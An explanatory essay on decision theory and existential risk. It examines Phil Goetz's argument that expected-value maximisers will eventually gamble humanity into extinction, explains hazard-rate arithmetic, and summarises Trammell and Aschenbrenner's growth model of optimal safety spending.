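# Does rationality reduce existential risk, and must rational policy maximise expected value?

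## The three assumptions and the ideas they rest on

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Game theory extends this to several agents whose choices affect one another. All three subjects bear on whether humanity would be safer if the people and institutions that make its decisions were more rational.

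In August 2009 Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason and decide well, argued that it might not be. A society of rational agents, on his account, may end by exterminating life, because each agent accepts tiny risks of catastrophe for the sake of real benefits. Other contributors attacked the argument in the comments. Goetz replied that he did not think it airtight, but that it had been worth something to any reader who had held one of three assumptions and now questioned it:

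1. Existential risk falls toward zero as decision-makers become more rational.
2. Acting rationally is always the best policy.
3. Rationality means maximising an expectation.

The first two assumptions depend on the third, which defines "rational". Suppose that maximising expected value sometimes requires accepting a small chance of extinction. Someone who equates rationality with maximising expected value then has trouble claiming that rationality reduces the risk to zero. Others can keep that claim by saying that an agent who takes such gambles is not fully rational. The dispute is therefore partly factual and partly about what "rational" means.

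### Four senses of "rational"

A laboratory deciding whether to run an experiment with a small chance of causing global disaster can be rational in different senses. It has accurate beliefs if its estimate of that chance fits the evidence. It pursues its own ends effectively if it runs the experiment exactly when doing so serves those ends best, whatever they are. Some people would call it rational only if it also showed concern for everyone's ends, and counted the harm to strangers and perhaps to future generations. All the laboratories as a group are rational if they arrive at an outcome that their members would choose over the alternatives.

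Technical definitions of rationality usually cover only accurate belief and the effective pursuit of goals. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Luke Muehlhauser used the name "Technical Rationality" for a method based on the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory, and on the cognitive science of how human brains fail to follow those laws. Neither source determines what a person should want. In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian likewise say that the decision theory they defend yields a form of utilitarianism only if one adds an impartial concern for welfare, and that it applies just as well to other values. Their example is Bob, who aims to eat as many corn fritters as possible and cares about little else. A perfectly rational Bob would protect humanity only to about the extent that extinction would stop him from eating fritters.

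The claim that rationality lowers existential risk is much more plausible for agents who reason well and care about everyone than for agents who reason well but care mostly about themselves. Goetz had the second kind in mind. Good reasoning by each member also doesn't guarantee a good result for the group, because each laboratory's decision may be correct by its own standards while their experiments together are more dangerous than any of them would like.

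### Why better reasoning ought to reduce the risk

There is a sensible, ordinary case for expecting rationality to reduce existential risk through better forecasts, less bias about rare disasters, and better coordination. All three ideas have a source in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), although that paper explains why ordinary risk management fails for existential risks and does not defend a thesis about rationality.

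Forecasting comes first because humanity cannot learn from its own extinction. People learned to handle other dangers, such as fires, epidemics and car accidents, largely by suffering them and adjusting afterwards. Bostrom concluded that humanity needs the foresight to anticipate new kinds of threat and the willingness to take preventive action and accept the burdens it brings. More rational people should be better at foresight, but their willingness to act depends on what they care about and who bears those burdens. Bostrom noted that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

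The argument about bias starts from the same lack of experience. Human fears and institutions developed in response to dangers that recur and leave survivors, such as predators, hostile tribes, poisonous food, earthquakes and plagues. Bostrom thought that even the worst of these did not settle the long-term fate of the species, and that our collective fear is probably badly matched to the size of threats we have never seen. If people underrate such threats, correcting the bias should make them more careful, but better knowledge can also reduce caution. Some of the scientists behind the first atomic bomb worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, which we now know was physically impossible. Knowing this would rightly have made them less cautious about that danger. The argument therefore also has to assume that people mostly err toward complacency. That seems plausible for unfamiliar risks,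 but it is an empirical claim and could be false of some of them.

Reducing existential risk is also a coordination problem. It is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods. *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms*, an earlier LessWrong post to which Goetz presented his own as a follow-up, makes a similar complaint about institutions generally. It argues that most past civilisations collapsed and that the Western one has no effective system for preserving itself over fifty years or more. Governments and philanthropists, on this account, react late and short-sightedly, as they have to global warming. The inference from past collapses to extinction is weak, because humanity outlived every one of them. The complaint about institutions is stronger, but it does not separate bad reasoning from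 failure to coordinate. A government that misjudges the climate is reasoning badly, but one that judges it correctly and waits for others to cut their emissions may be reasoning quite well from a national point of view. Training in rationality would correct the misjudgment but might not end the waiting.

One reply is that rationality changes which causes people support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, suggests something similar in *Rationality*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He says many causes benefit from the spread of rationality because people need slightly more of it than usual to see the point of those causes. He presents his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as an extreme case, since after years of slow progress he turned to creating rationalists directly. This account of one founder's strategy shows that people working on existential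 risk have acted on something close to the first of Goetz's three assumptions, but it is not evidence that the resulting rationalists reduce any risk.

The ordinary case also leaves out that the abilities that help people foresee dangers help them create dangers too. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The researchers showed no ordinary failure of reasoning and were good at pursuing their end, but their work also produced a method for making viruses deadlier, which quickly appeared in the open literature. Whether rationality reduces existential risk on balance depends on whether the danger or the protection grows faster, and none of the three strands settles that.

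### Expected value, expected utility and a ceiling

The expected value of an option is the average amount of some good across its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian illustrate this with two charities. Charity A will certainly save one life. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none. The expected value of A is 1 life and that of B is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so an agent who maximises expected lives saved gives to B.

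Expected utility is the same weighted sum, but it replaces the number of lives with a utility function, which is a set of numbers that represents the agent's preferences between gambles. If utility equals the number of lives, the two sums are the same. But suppose that each further life adds less utility than the one before, so that the utility of saving *n* lives is √*n*. Then A has an expected utility of 1, and B has 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, so this agent gives to A. It is still maximising an expectation, just as the agent who gives to B is, and it would give to B if B offered a 1% chance of saving more than 10,000 lives.

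With bounded utility there may be no such prize, because a bounded utility function has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. Suppose the utility of saving *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A then scores 1/11, or about 0.091, and B scores 0.01 × 0.990, or about 0.0099. B's score stays below 0.01 however many lives its prize would save, so this agent will always prefer one certain life to a 1% chance of any prize.

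The three functions above all satisfy the formal requirement to maximise expected utility, so choosing the right one for lives is a moral question. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian think that saving ten lives is ten times as important as saving one. One of their arguments is based on what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and A rescues one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of survival under A and a 1% chance under B, so all of them would vote for B. This is a good argument for that case, but it does not show that every kind of value grows without limit.

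An expectation is also not a prediction, since B will most likely save nobody. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian are careful not to rest their case on results evening out over many tries. They wouldn't even out here, because B distributes an old drug against a new strain of a disease, and the 1% is the chance that the drug works at all. If it doesn't, a donor could choose B a hundred times and never save anyone. Repetition is even less help in a gamble with extinction, because one loss rules out further tries. The case for maximising therefore has to rest on something other than long-run averages, and its defenders usually appeal to axioms about consistent preference.

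### Where zero is

Those axioms leave open the zero point and the unit of an agent's utility scale. Multiplying all of the agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. Utility is like temperature in this way. A day at 20°C is not "twice as hot" as a day at 10°C, because the ratio changes when the same temperatures are converted to 68°F and 50°F.

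Phrases such as "a 1% gain in utility" or "double your utility" therefore have no definite meaning until somebody says which outcome counts as zero. Suppose an agent assigns 0 to death, 50 to life as it is and 51 to life with some improvement, so that the improvement is a 2% gain. The agent will accept a risk *p* of death to get it if (1 − *p*) × 51 is more than 50, which means any *p* below 1/51, or about 1.96%. If we add 950 to every figure, death becomes 950, life as it is 1,000 and the improved life 1,001. The gain shrinks to 0.1%, but the highest acceptable risk is still 1/51, because the agent's preferences haven't changed.

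The change of scale preserves the ratio of two differences, the gap between the improved life and the present one divided by the gap between the improved life and death. Percentage gains translate directly into acceptable risks of death only when death is set at zero. On that scale, saying that an improvement is worth a 1% gain means that the agent would take roughly a 1% risk of dying for it. Many people who would like a modestly better life would not take that risk, so the improvement is not worth 1% to them on that scale.

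### Acts, policies and hazard rates

An act is one choice at one moment, while a policy is a rule or disposition, settled in advance, that determines many acts. When other people respond to what they expect an agent to do, the best policy may require an act that isn't the best one available at the time. Bostrom mentions that a state may gain an advantage by deliberately making its weapons or control systems risky, to make a threat that leaves something to chance. Once the threat has failed, disaster benefits nobody, so the act looks senseless, but the policy may still have been useful if it kept rivals away. "Acting rationally is always the best policy" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the best policy is to choose the best act on each occasion, or that a rational agent picks the best policy and sticks to it, even when another act would be better.

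Policies also matter because they are applied repeatedly. A 1% chance of catastrophe may look tolerable if taken once, but a policy of accepting that chance every century has about a 63% probability of leading to catastrophe within a hundred centuries.

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The chance of surviving a given century is one minus its hazard, and the chance of surviving several centuries is the product of those chances. If the hazard is constant at 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. For 1,000 centuries it is about 1 in 23,000. With any constant hazard above zero, however small, the chance of survival approaches zero over time. A smaller hazard only lengthens the average wait before catastrophe, which is 100 centuries at 1% and a million centuries at one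 in a million.

A falling hazard can leave some chance of surviving for ever. If the hazard is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, the hazards add up to 20% and the chance of surviving for ever is about 81%. The sum of the hazards over all future time is the cumulative risk, and long-run survival is possible only if that sum is finite. The cumulative risk is not a probability. In this example it is 20%, while the chance of catastrophe is about 19%, and with a constant hazard it is infinite.

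So it is not enough to show that the hazard rate tends to zero. If the halving starts at 50% instead of 10%, the hazard is below 0.1% by the tenth century, but the chance of catastrophe at some point is about 71%, nearly all of it in the first few centuries. A slow decline is worse. Suppose the hazard is 1/100 in the first century, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third, and so on. The hazard still approaches zero, but the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 99/(99 + *n*), which is one half after 99 centuries, 1% after 9,801, and zero in the limit.

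The claim that existential risk falls toward zero as decision-makers become more rational could thus be true of the hazard rate even if humanity is almost certain to perish. The claim also relates risk to rationality rather than to time. If rationality stops increasing before it is perfect and a constant hazard remains, however small, catastrophe is still bound to happen eventually.

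## The argument that rational agents will eventually end life

Goetz said outright that he doesn't call a decision to exterminate life rational. His argument is about people who never want extinction, and it has three premises:

1. Agents who maximise expected utility accept a small risk of ending all life when they get a large enough benefit in return.
2. Choices of this kind keep coming up for as long as civilisation lasts.
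3. Civilisation never reaches a state in which the risk becomes negligible and stays that way.

Goetz concluded that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run and that humanity will not outgrow the problem. These conclusions follow only if the hazard rate does not fall fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite.

Goetz illustrates the first premise with the wartime test of the first atomic bomb, whose makers had reportedly put the chance of incinerating the Earth at three in a million. Each of them would lose about thirty years of life whether the atmosphere ignited or they died in a lost war. Because the losses are equal, only the probabilities matter, and Goetz thought death or conquest without the bomb was much more likely than three in a million. A commenter objected that the bomb-makers might care about children and grandchildren who would outlive them. This could reverse the decision,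 but only if they cared a lot. If the bomb cuts a scientist's own chance of dying in the war by one percentage point, the test is worth the risk unless the scientist regards the end of all life as more than about 3,300 times as bad as their own death. Many people would say it is far worse than that, although they would also have to count everyone else a defeat would kill.

### How long life would last

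Suppose that once a century somebody takes a gamble with a chance *p* of ending life. The probability that life survives the first *n* − 1 gambles and ends with the *n*th is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Multiplying this by *n* and summing over every *n* gives the mean number of gambles, 1/*p*. When *p* is three in a million, the mean is 333,333 gambles, or about 33.3 million years. Goetz set up the same sum but gave the answer as 33,777,000 years, which is about 1.3% too high but doesn't affect his argument.

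Catastrophe could come well before or after the mean of 33.3 million years. On these numbers, there is about a 3% chance that it happens in the first million years and a 37% chance that life outlasts the mean.

Goetz then reached a much shorter estimate by assuming that important events come faster and faster, so that a century's worth of dangerous choices takes less and less calendar time. When the pace doubles every *D* years, the first *T* calendar years contain as many events as (*D*/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) years at the original pace. This total reaches 33.3 million years after about 1,780 calendar years if the pace doubles every century, and after about 47 if it doubles every two years. Goetz gave rounder figures of 2,000 and 40. He took the two-year doubling from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and said that he did not recommend it.

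The drop from millions of years to thousands results from exponential growth. After eighteen doublings, people would be taking about 262,000 gambles a century, and a century at that rate would have a 54% chance of ending in catastrophe. The size of each risk then hardly matters. Making every gamble a thousand times safer would add only about ten doublings, which is 1,000 years in the slower case and 20 in the faster one.

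So the short figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that the pace keeps doubling, which is the weakest part of the calculation. One commenter compared this to the growth of a rat population with a pile of grain, which also cannot continue for ever. If the pace kept doubling for 1,000 years and then levelled off, the mean wait from that point would be about 33,000 years. It is also unclear how much the speed-up should worry us on Goetz's own terms, since the 1,780 years would contain as many events as the 33.3 million.

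Goetz thought his inputs were conservative. He expected the true risk to be well above three in a million per century and to grow with population and technology. One commenter agreed, arguing that the bomb's makers should have allowed at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in their safety calculation. Another dismissed all such numbers as wild guesses presented as mathematics. The second commenter has a point, because the figure is a second-hand estimate of one event that turned out to be physically impossible. The calculation is best read as an illustration of how a tiny repeated risk adds up.

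### What a 1% gain is worth

Goetz thought people could be led to gamble with extinction even without a war. He claimed that a 1% improvement in utility over an agent's lifespan exactly balances a 1% chance of destroying the universe. If the agent's present utility is 1 and destruction has a utility of 0, the agent accepts a risk *p* when (1 − *p*) × 1.01 is greater than 1, which means any *p* below 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.990%. Goetz was therefore wrong to say that a maximiser could not refuse a risk of 0.999%, because 0.99001 × 1.01 is 0.99991, slightly less than its present utility.

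The larger problem is that the argument assigns destruction a value of zero. If the agent assigns it −1 instead, the highest acceptable risk drops to about 0.50%. Goetz allowed for this exception and thought it worth exploring. But once destruction is set at zero, the exchange holds by definition and doesn't establish which real benefits are worth 1%.

Goetz deliberately chose modest examples of real benefits. Humanity lets physicists continue their work, at some risk that one of them will discover a way to destroy the planet, in return for better video game graphics and smaller iPods. He also put the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at around one in a million, and thought the collider would probably improve our lives by more than one part in a million. Its safety assessors had put the risk at no more than 1 in 10^31. Goetz distrusted this figure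 because he guessed that any such paper has at least a one-in-ten chance of containing an arithmetic error. That is a fair reason to doubt the assessors' figure, but an error in a safety proof doesn't make the collider dangerous, so it gives little support to Goetz's own estimate of one in a million.

The trade is quite believable for a selfish agent. *Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts an American's chance of dying in a car crash in a given year at roughly 1 in 10,000. At that rate, Americans run a one-in-a-million risk of death about every four days, mostly for ordinary convenience. Someone who cares about the end of the world only because they would die in it has no obvious reason to treat that risk differently.

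The exchange also assumes that the scale already includes everything the agent cares about, including how the choice affects later survival. The same post asks what it could mean to double the expected value of the universe while holding the risk of extinction constant, when a change that large would massively alter the risk. A 1% gain raises a milder version of this problem. Nuclear technology might have killed everyone, as one of Goetz's commenters noted, but it might also have powered ships that could carry people away from Earth.

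Refusing a risk can be dangerous for the same reason. One commenter accused Goetz of omission bias, which is judging harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. Another suggested that victorious Nazis might have released a plague that got out of control, and would probably have built nuclear weapons in any case. Suppose an act carries an immediate extinction risk of one in a million but removes two in a million of later risk. A maximiser who cares about survival would take the gamble, and humanity would be safer. This supports Goetz's claim that rational agents accept such risks, but adding up the accepted risks does not show that rationality has made extinction more likely.

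In a different reply, a commenter accepted the 1% arithmetic for a single choice but denied that real choices look like that. The commenter said that an agent can almost always stake less than everything, and generally should, because ruin also destroys every later opportunity to gain. A laboratory might get most of the benefit from a smaller experiment, or wait until it understands the danger better. Goetz therefore needs cases where the benefit can't be had without the risk, or where the safer version has drawbacks that outweigh the risk it avoids. Such cases surely exist, but they are rarer than his examples suggest. *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox*, another forum post, speculates that advanced civilisations might accept bets with high enough payoffs until they no longer exist, but says it is unclear what those bets would be.

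### The ways out

Goetz considered six ways his conclusion might fail. The most familiar is that life might spread through space faster than destruction can follow. He answered that people may learn to make the Sun explode, or to release the energy of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy. Disasters on different planets might also be connected, since a disease can travel and a bomb that destroys one planet may provoke retaliation against another. His main objection was that history can speed up exponentially, while the speed of light limits how fast anyone can flee.

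The commenters were not persuaded by the exploding black hole, and Goetz conceded that it was a hand-waving example from a non-physicist. One commenter argued that if such weapons were possible, we would see other civilisations destroying galaxies, but another replied that there may be no other civilisations. The speed of light also limits weapons, so no weapon could catch settlers who left early enough and fast enough.

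Disasters that can spread between planets are the more serious worry. If five planets each have an independent 10% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000, and each new planet makes it ten times smaller. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that reaches every planet, no number of planets will bring the total risk below that. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a post about what follows if existential risk is high, found it strange to hold the risk constant while the population grows, since 10^20 people should be harder to wipe out than 10^10. Goetz leaned the other way, suggesting that ten million people confined to Earth might be safer from man-made disasters. A larger population is harder to wipe out but includes more people capable of starting a catastrophe. Which effect is stronger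 depends on how easily disasters spread between settlements, which nobody knows yet.

Perfect defence is the second way out. Goetz wanted the chance of catastrophe to be below one in a million per century, and he knew of no defensive technology with so low a failure rate. A commenter showed that this confuses the failure rate of the defence with the chance of catastrophe. If attacks threaten life with a probability of three in a million per century, a defence that fails a third of the time brings the risk down to one in a million. A defence that fails once in a million times would bring it down to three in a trillion, with a mean wait of about 33 trillion years before catastrophe. But life could have a chance of surviving for ever only if the defence kept improving.

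The number of dangerous technologies may also be finite. Goetz expected a gap after each new invention, in which people can destroy life but have not yet learned to prevent it. If the laws of physics allow only 1,000 such inventions and each gap carries a risk of three in a million, the total risk is only about 0.3%. This total assumes that old weapons also stay under control after the defences against them have matured, which would be especially hard with biological weapons. Goetz considered that discovery might end, but he thought people would then fight more out of boredom, as he believed medieval nobles had done.

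As for an end to conflict, Goetz noted that people had also believed in steady progress toward peace just before the First World War, and argued that evolution favours those who fight over those who don't. Commenters answered that war destroys capital, which is much harder to create than to destroy, and that peaceful groups can do well if they retaliate when attacked. An aggressor gains only from neighbours who don't fight back. This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but Goetz had a better argument, which is that the gambles don't require any conflict. People run climate risks to live comfortably, and people in a peaceful world would presumably still want to pursue physics.

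People who expected to live for millions of years might take better care of the future. Goetz replied that lifespan cancels out, because someone who lives longer has more to lose but also more time to enjoy the benefit of taking a risk. That is true only of benefits that last. A pleasure that lasts thirty years and is worth 1% of a thirty-year life is worth only 0.001% of a 30,000-year life. Goetz granted that long-lived agents might refuse to risk everything for a temporary benefit, but he expected benefits to grow over time, as those of discovering the law of gravity have.

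His more important objection was that agents discount the future, probably exponentially, because it is uncertain. On his own figures, this uncertainty justifies little discounting. If the only reason for discounting is a three-in-a-million chance per century that there will be no future, a benefit a million years away keeps about 97% of its weight. Someone in the thread suggested that forecasts also become more spread out with distance, but a wider spread does not by itself lower the expected value. Uncertainty about whether an effect will last is a good reason to discount most benefits, but it does not apply to extinction, the one effect that is certain to last.

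Heavy discounting must therefore come from caring less about benefits simply because they come later. Agents who do that may well ignore extinction. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future of equally good years counts for only about as much as a hundred years at full weight. *Rationalists don't care about the future*, another LessWrong post, concludes that for agents who discount, even the inevitable extinction of all life scarcely matters in a utility calculation. Spreading into space doesn't change this, because settlers who travel no faster than light reach a number of stars that grows at most with the cube of time, and an exponential discount eventually reduces the value of later benefits faster than that number grows. But the argument depends on what the agents value, and an agent can reason flawlessly without discounting in this way. Goetz himself suspected that long lives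 might offer a way out that he had not found.

The fifth possibility is that people's values change and they stop trading tiny chances of extinction for other gains. Goetz thought people were too selfish for this, citing the American national debt as evidence, and argued that selfish agents would outcompete unselfish ones in any case. Commenters pointed out that most people, though not selfless, care about at least a few others, and that evolution rewards surviving offspring, which selfishness may not produce. One added that agents can't choose their utility functions, because a utility function only describes preferences they already have. That is true of an individual making a decision, but a society's values can still change over generations.

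Goetz's better answer was that unselfishness changes the acceptable risk less than people think. Someone who counts the harm to everyone must also count everyone's benefits, and if everyone gains 1%, the acceptable risk is still about 1%. This holds as long as the people who gain are also the people who stand to lose. Suppose instead that only the present generation gains, but extinction would also prevent the lives of 99 later generations of the same size. The highest acceptable risk then falls to about 0.01%. It returns to about 1% if every later generation inherits the benefit, as it might inherit a scientific discovery. Concern for descendants is therefore a strong reason not to risk extinction for this year's graphics cards, but a much weaker reason not to risk it for lasting knowledge.

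The last way to avoid this outcome is a singleton, a single authority powerful enough to control what the whole world does, which could in principle forbid every dangerous gamble. One commenter expected something like this from a benevolent AI, which he hoped others would build before anyone deployed self-replicating nanotechnology. Goetz disliked the prospect, though he did not argue that a singleton would fail to keep life going. He said he would almost rather let the universe enjoy itself for 34 million years and then die. He also advised waiting a few thousand years before creating a singleton, because it would be hard to undo. This advice is hard to reconcile with his estimate that life might have only 2,000 years left.

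### Which premises the conclusion depends on

Whether dangerous choices keep recurring and whether civilisation ever becomes safe are factual questions, but they concern a future so distant that there is little direct evidence about them. Whether agents accept small extinction risks depends partly on facts about how large the risks and benefits are and how selfish people turn out to be, and partly on value judgements about how bad extinction is compared with everything else and how much later lives count.

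The argument depends on the risks never running out or shrinking fast enough to give life a chance of surviving indefinitely, and this is the claim for which Goetz had the least evidence. Most of its other supporting claims, such as those about selfish agents, war and accelerating history, aren't necessary. People who care deeply about their descendants would still eventually die out if they accepted some fixed risk of extinction in every century, however small.

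Goetz tried to defend the argument in the comments. One contributor pointed out that even a small probability that the list of dangerous technologies is finite would defeat it. Goetz replied that the universe gets only one trial, so this hope "only has to be false once". The contributor answered that Goetz had then shown only that rationality might doom civilisation, as far as anyone knows. The contributor was right. Goetz can say that we may well be doomed, but not that doom is inevitable, because a 10% chance that the list is finite and a 50% chance of surviving everything on it would give at least a 5% chance of long-run survival.

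Goetz's premises also don't establish his claim that becoming more rational only makes our doom more certain. They describe what rational agents do, but the claim compares those agents with less rational ones, who might take the same gambles through carelessness and get less in return. Goetz even expected the actual risk to be higher than rational agents would choose, because the people who take the gambles do not bear all the losses. If so, a society that chose rationally as a whole would be safer than the present one, although its risk would still not fall to zero.

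## Models in which optimal policy lowers the hazard rate

Goetz assumed that rational people would never stop trading small chances of extinction for modest benefits, but they might stop as they got richer. Another 1% of income matters less to someone already comfortable, and that person also has a better life to lose. A rich society might therefore pay to remove dangers that a poorer one tolerated.

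Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned this idea into an economic model. They found that under the best possible policy, a society has some chance of surviving forever if and only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer.

### How the model works

A single planner chooses policy for society. The level of technology, *A*, is the most society could consume at a given time, and it grows at a constant rate *g*. The planner lets people consume a share *x* of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. Actual consumption, *C*, is therefore *A* × *x*.

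The hazard rate depends on both technology and policy:

hazard = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

A 1% rise in technology raises the hazard by about α% if *x* stays the same, and a 1% cut in *x* lowers it by about β%. The model assumes that α is above zero, so new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless the planner responds. This assumption strongly favours the pessimists' case, since some inventions, such as vaccines, reduce risk directly. The model also assumes that β is greater than α and greater than 1.

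Consumption gives utility of (*C*^(1 − γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log *C* if γ is 1. The curvature, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. Death has a utility of zero, and so does a life with consumption of 1, so *C* measures consumption in multiples of the level at which living is no better than being dead. Utility has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1, and no ceiling otherwise.

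The planner maximises the sum of all future utility, giving each moment less weight the later it comes and the less likely civilisation is to survive until then. The planner therefore maximises expected discounted utility, and treats extinction as bad only because it cuts off later utility.

### Why the hazard rises and then falls

When people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and have less to lose, so the planner sets *x* to 1 and adopts each new technology as it arrives. The hazard then grows at α times the growth rate of technology. But as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and the future more, and eventually a little more safety is worth more than the consumption they would give up for it. From then on, the planner gives up a growing share of what people could consume. If γ is at least 1, the hazard falls toward zero. Economists call this rise and fall a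 Kuznets curve, and pollution follows a similar path in a 1998 model by Nancy Stokey.

The speed of the fall depends on a balance that the planner has to keep. Letting people consume 1% more at some moment adds utility equal to about 1% of *C*^(1 − γ). It also raises the hazard by about β%. The expected loss is β% of the hazard multiplied by *v*, the expected value of civilisation's whole discounted future. Once the planner has started to buy safety, the gain and the loss must be equal:

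*C*^(1 − γ) = β × hazard × *v*

Otherwise the planner could do better by choosing slightly more or slightly less consumption.

If γ is above 1, the left-hand side shrinks toward zero as consumption grows, because each 1% increase in consumption adds less utility than the one before. *v* can't grow without limit, since utility has a ceiling and the planner discounts the future. For the two sides to stay equal, the hazard must therefore eventually shrink at the same rate as the left-hand side. Consumption grows exponentially in this model, so the hazard falls exponentially and the cumulative risk is finite.

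If γ is 1, a 1% increase in consumption adds the same utility however rich people are, and the left-hand side is always 1. The value of the future grows roughly in proportion to time, so the hazard falls like 1/*t*, which is too slow to keep the cumulative risk finite. If γ is below 1, the left-hand side and *v* eventually grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. The probability of long-run survival is therefore positive if and only if γ is greater than 1.

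### What the planner achieves

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2, and the growth rate and discount rate are both 2% a year. They count time from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is about year 75. They choose the remaining parameters so that the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year, a figure from the *Stern Review* on climate change, and a year of life is worth about four times a year's consumption. Present consumption is then about nine times the level at which life is no better than death.

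The hazard keeps rising until about year 100, when it peaks at just under 0.2% a year. In the long run it falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes around 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving forever, starting from today, is about 65%. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the planner has started spending on safety, because the hazard declines so slowly.

The sacrifices are also much larger than anything governments now consider. By year 400, people consume only about 2.5% of what they could, though they are still about sixteen times richer than today because technology has grown so much.

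The table compares this case with two lower values of γ, keeping the other numbers the same. Its second and third columns give the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for a permanent 1% rise in consumption, if consumption would otherwise stay constant.

| γ | Acceptable risk at today's consumption | Acceptable risk at 100 times today's | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
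|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25% | 0.017% | falls by 0.4% a year | about 65% |
| 1 | 0.45% | 0.15% | falls like 1/*t* | zero |
| 0.5 | 0.74% | 0.51% | settles near 0.5% a year | zero |

Goetz's argument works almost exactly as he described when γ is 0.5. However rich people become, the planner will accept at least a 0.5% risk of extinction for another 1% of consumption. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, catastrophe comes after 200 years on average. If the society had frozen its technology at today's level, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, the average would have been 1,000 years. The planner knowingly shortens civilisation's expected life and is right to do so by the standard of expected utility.

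When γ is 1.5, his argument fails because the risks shrink fast enough, even though the planner never stops accepting some risk. If nobody ever gave up consumption for safety, the hazard would instead keep growing at 2% a year, and the chance of surviving even the next two centuries would be well under 10%.

Still, a planner who maximises expected utility never makes extinction as unlikely as possible in this model. Giving up slightly more consumption would always lower the hazard further, but at some point the planner prefers the consumption. In *Is Sustainable Growth Optimal?* (1995), Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon found conditions under which the growth path with the highest expected utility also has the lowest chance of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite that result but point out that the two goals never perfectly align in their model.

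The discount rate doesn't affect whether γ has to be above 1. Even people who discount at 2% a year, and so give almost no weight to anything a few centuries away, care about the coming decades, and once they are rich enough, that alone justifies large sacrifices for safety. Patience still lowers the hazard rate. In the example with γ at 1.5, halving the discount rate eventually lowers the hazard by about 43%, while doubling the level of technology lowers it by only about 13%. The paper describes the effects of wealth and patience as comparable, but with these values of α and β, γ would have to be above 3 for wealth to have the larger effect.

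### What the result depends on

The condition that β is greater than α means that the hazard would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and spent all the gains from new technology on safety. If α and β were equal, the hazard would depend only on total consumption, so it could fall only if consumption did. If α were larger, even constant consumption would become increasingly dangerous. In either case, humanity could survive forever only by letting consumption fall toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

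Estimates by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley provide some evidence about β. Spending $400 billion on well-chosen safety measures over a decade might reduce the risk of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That would cut the risk by at least 5% for about 0.06% of the world's consumption, which implies that β is above 86. The estimate is rough and describes the first and cheapest measures. The model requires sacrifices to remain effective even when people are already giving up more than nine-tenths of what they could consume, and nobody has evidence about that.

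The form of the hazard function also matters. In another version, each extra unit of safety equipment has an independent chance of preventing a disaster. The same level of safety then takes less spending, and with γ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%. But for some other functions, γ above 1 isn't enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. With γ at 1.5, the hazard for these functions falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of consumption, so consumption also has to grow faster than the square of time.

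In the basic model, the planner also spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks, but the real world already spends something. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that assuming the first small sacrifices are extremely effective fixes this. Safety spending and the hazard rate then rise together for a while, and the long-run results don't change.

A more serious assumption is that the planner knows the hazard function. Suppose the true hazard is always twice as high as the planner believes, and the planner never finds out. The chance of survival in the example then drops from 65% to about 42%. If the true hazard is ten times as high, survival is still possible, as the theorem requires, but the chance is only about 1%. Being wrong about β could be worse, because the planner might pursue growth in the mistaken belief that it will be able to afford safety later.

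The value of γ is also uncertain. The figure of 1.5 is a central estimate from macroeconomics, where researchers infer it from how people spread their spending over time, invest in risky assets and decide how much to work. These choices are evidence about people at present levels of wealth, but the threshold depends on how utility changes when people are hundreds or thousands of times richer. It is a strong assumption that the same value applies at those levels.

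Finally, one planner decides for everybody. Rival governments might spend more on dangerous weapons as they get richer, simply because they fear each other.

### Faster growth and stagnation

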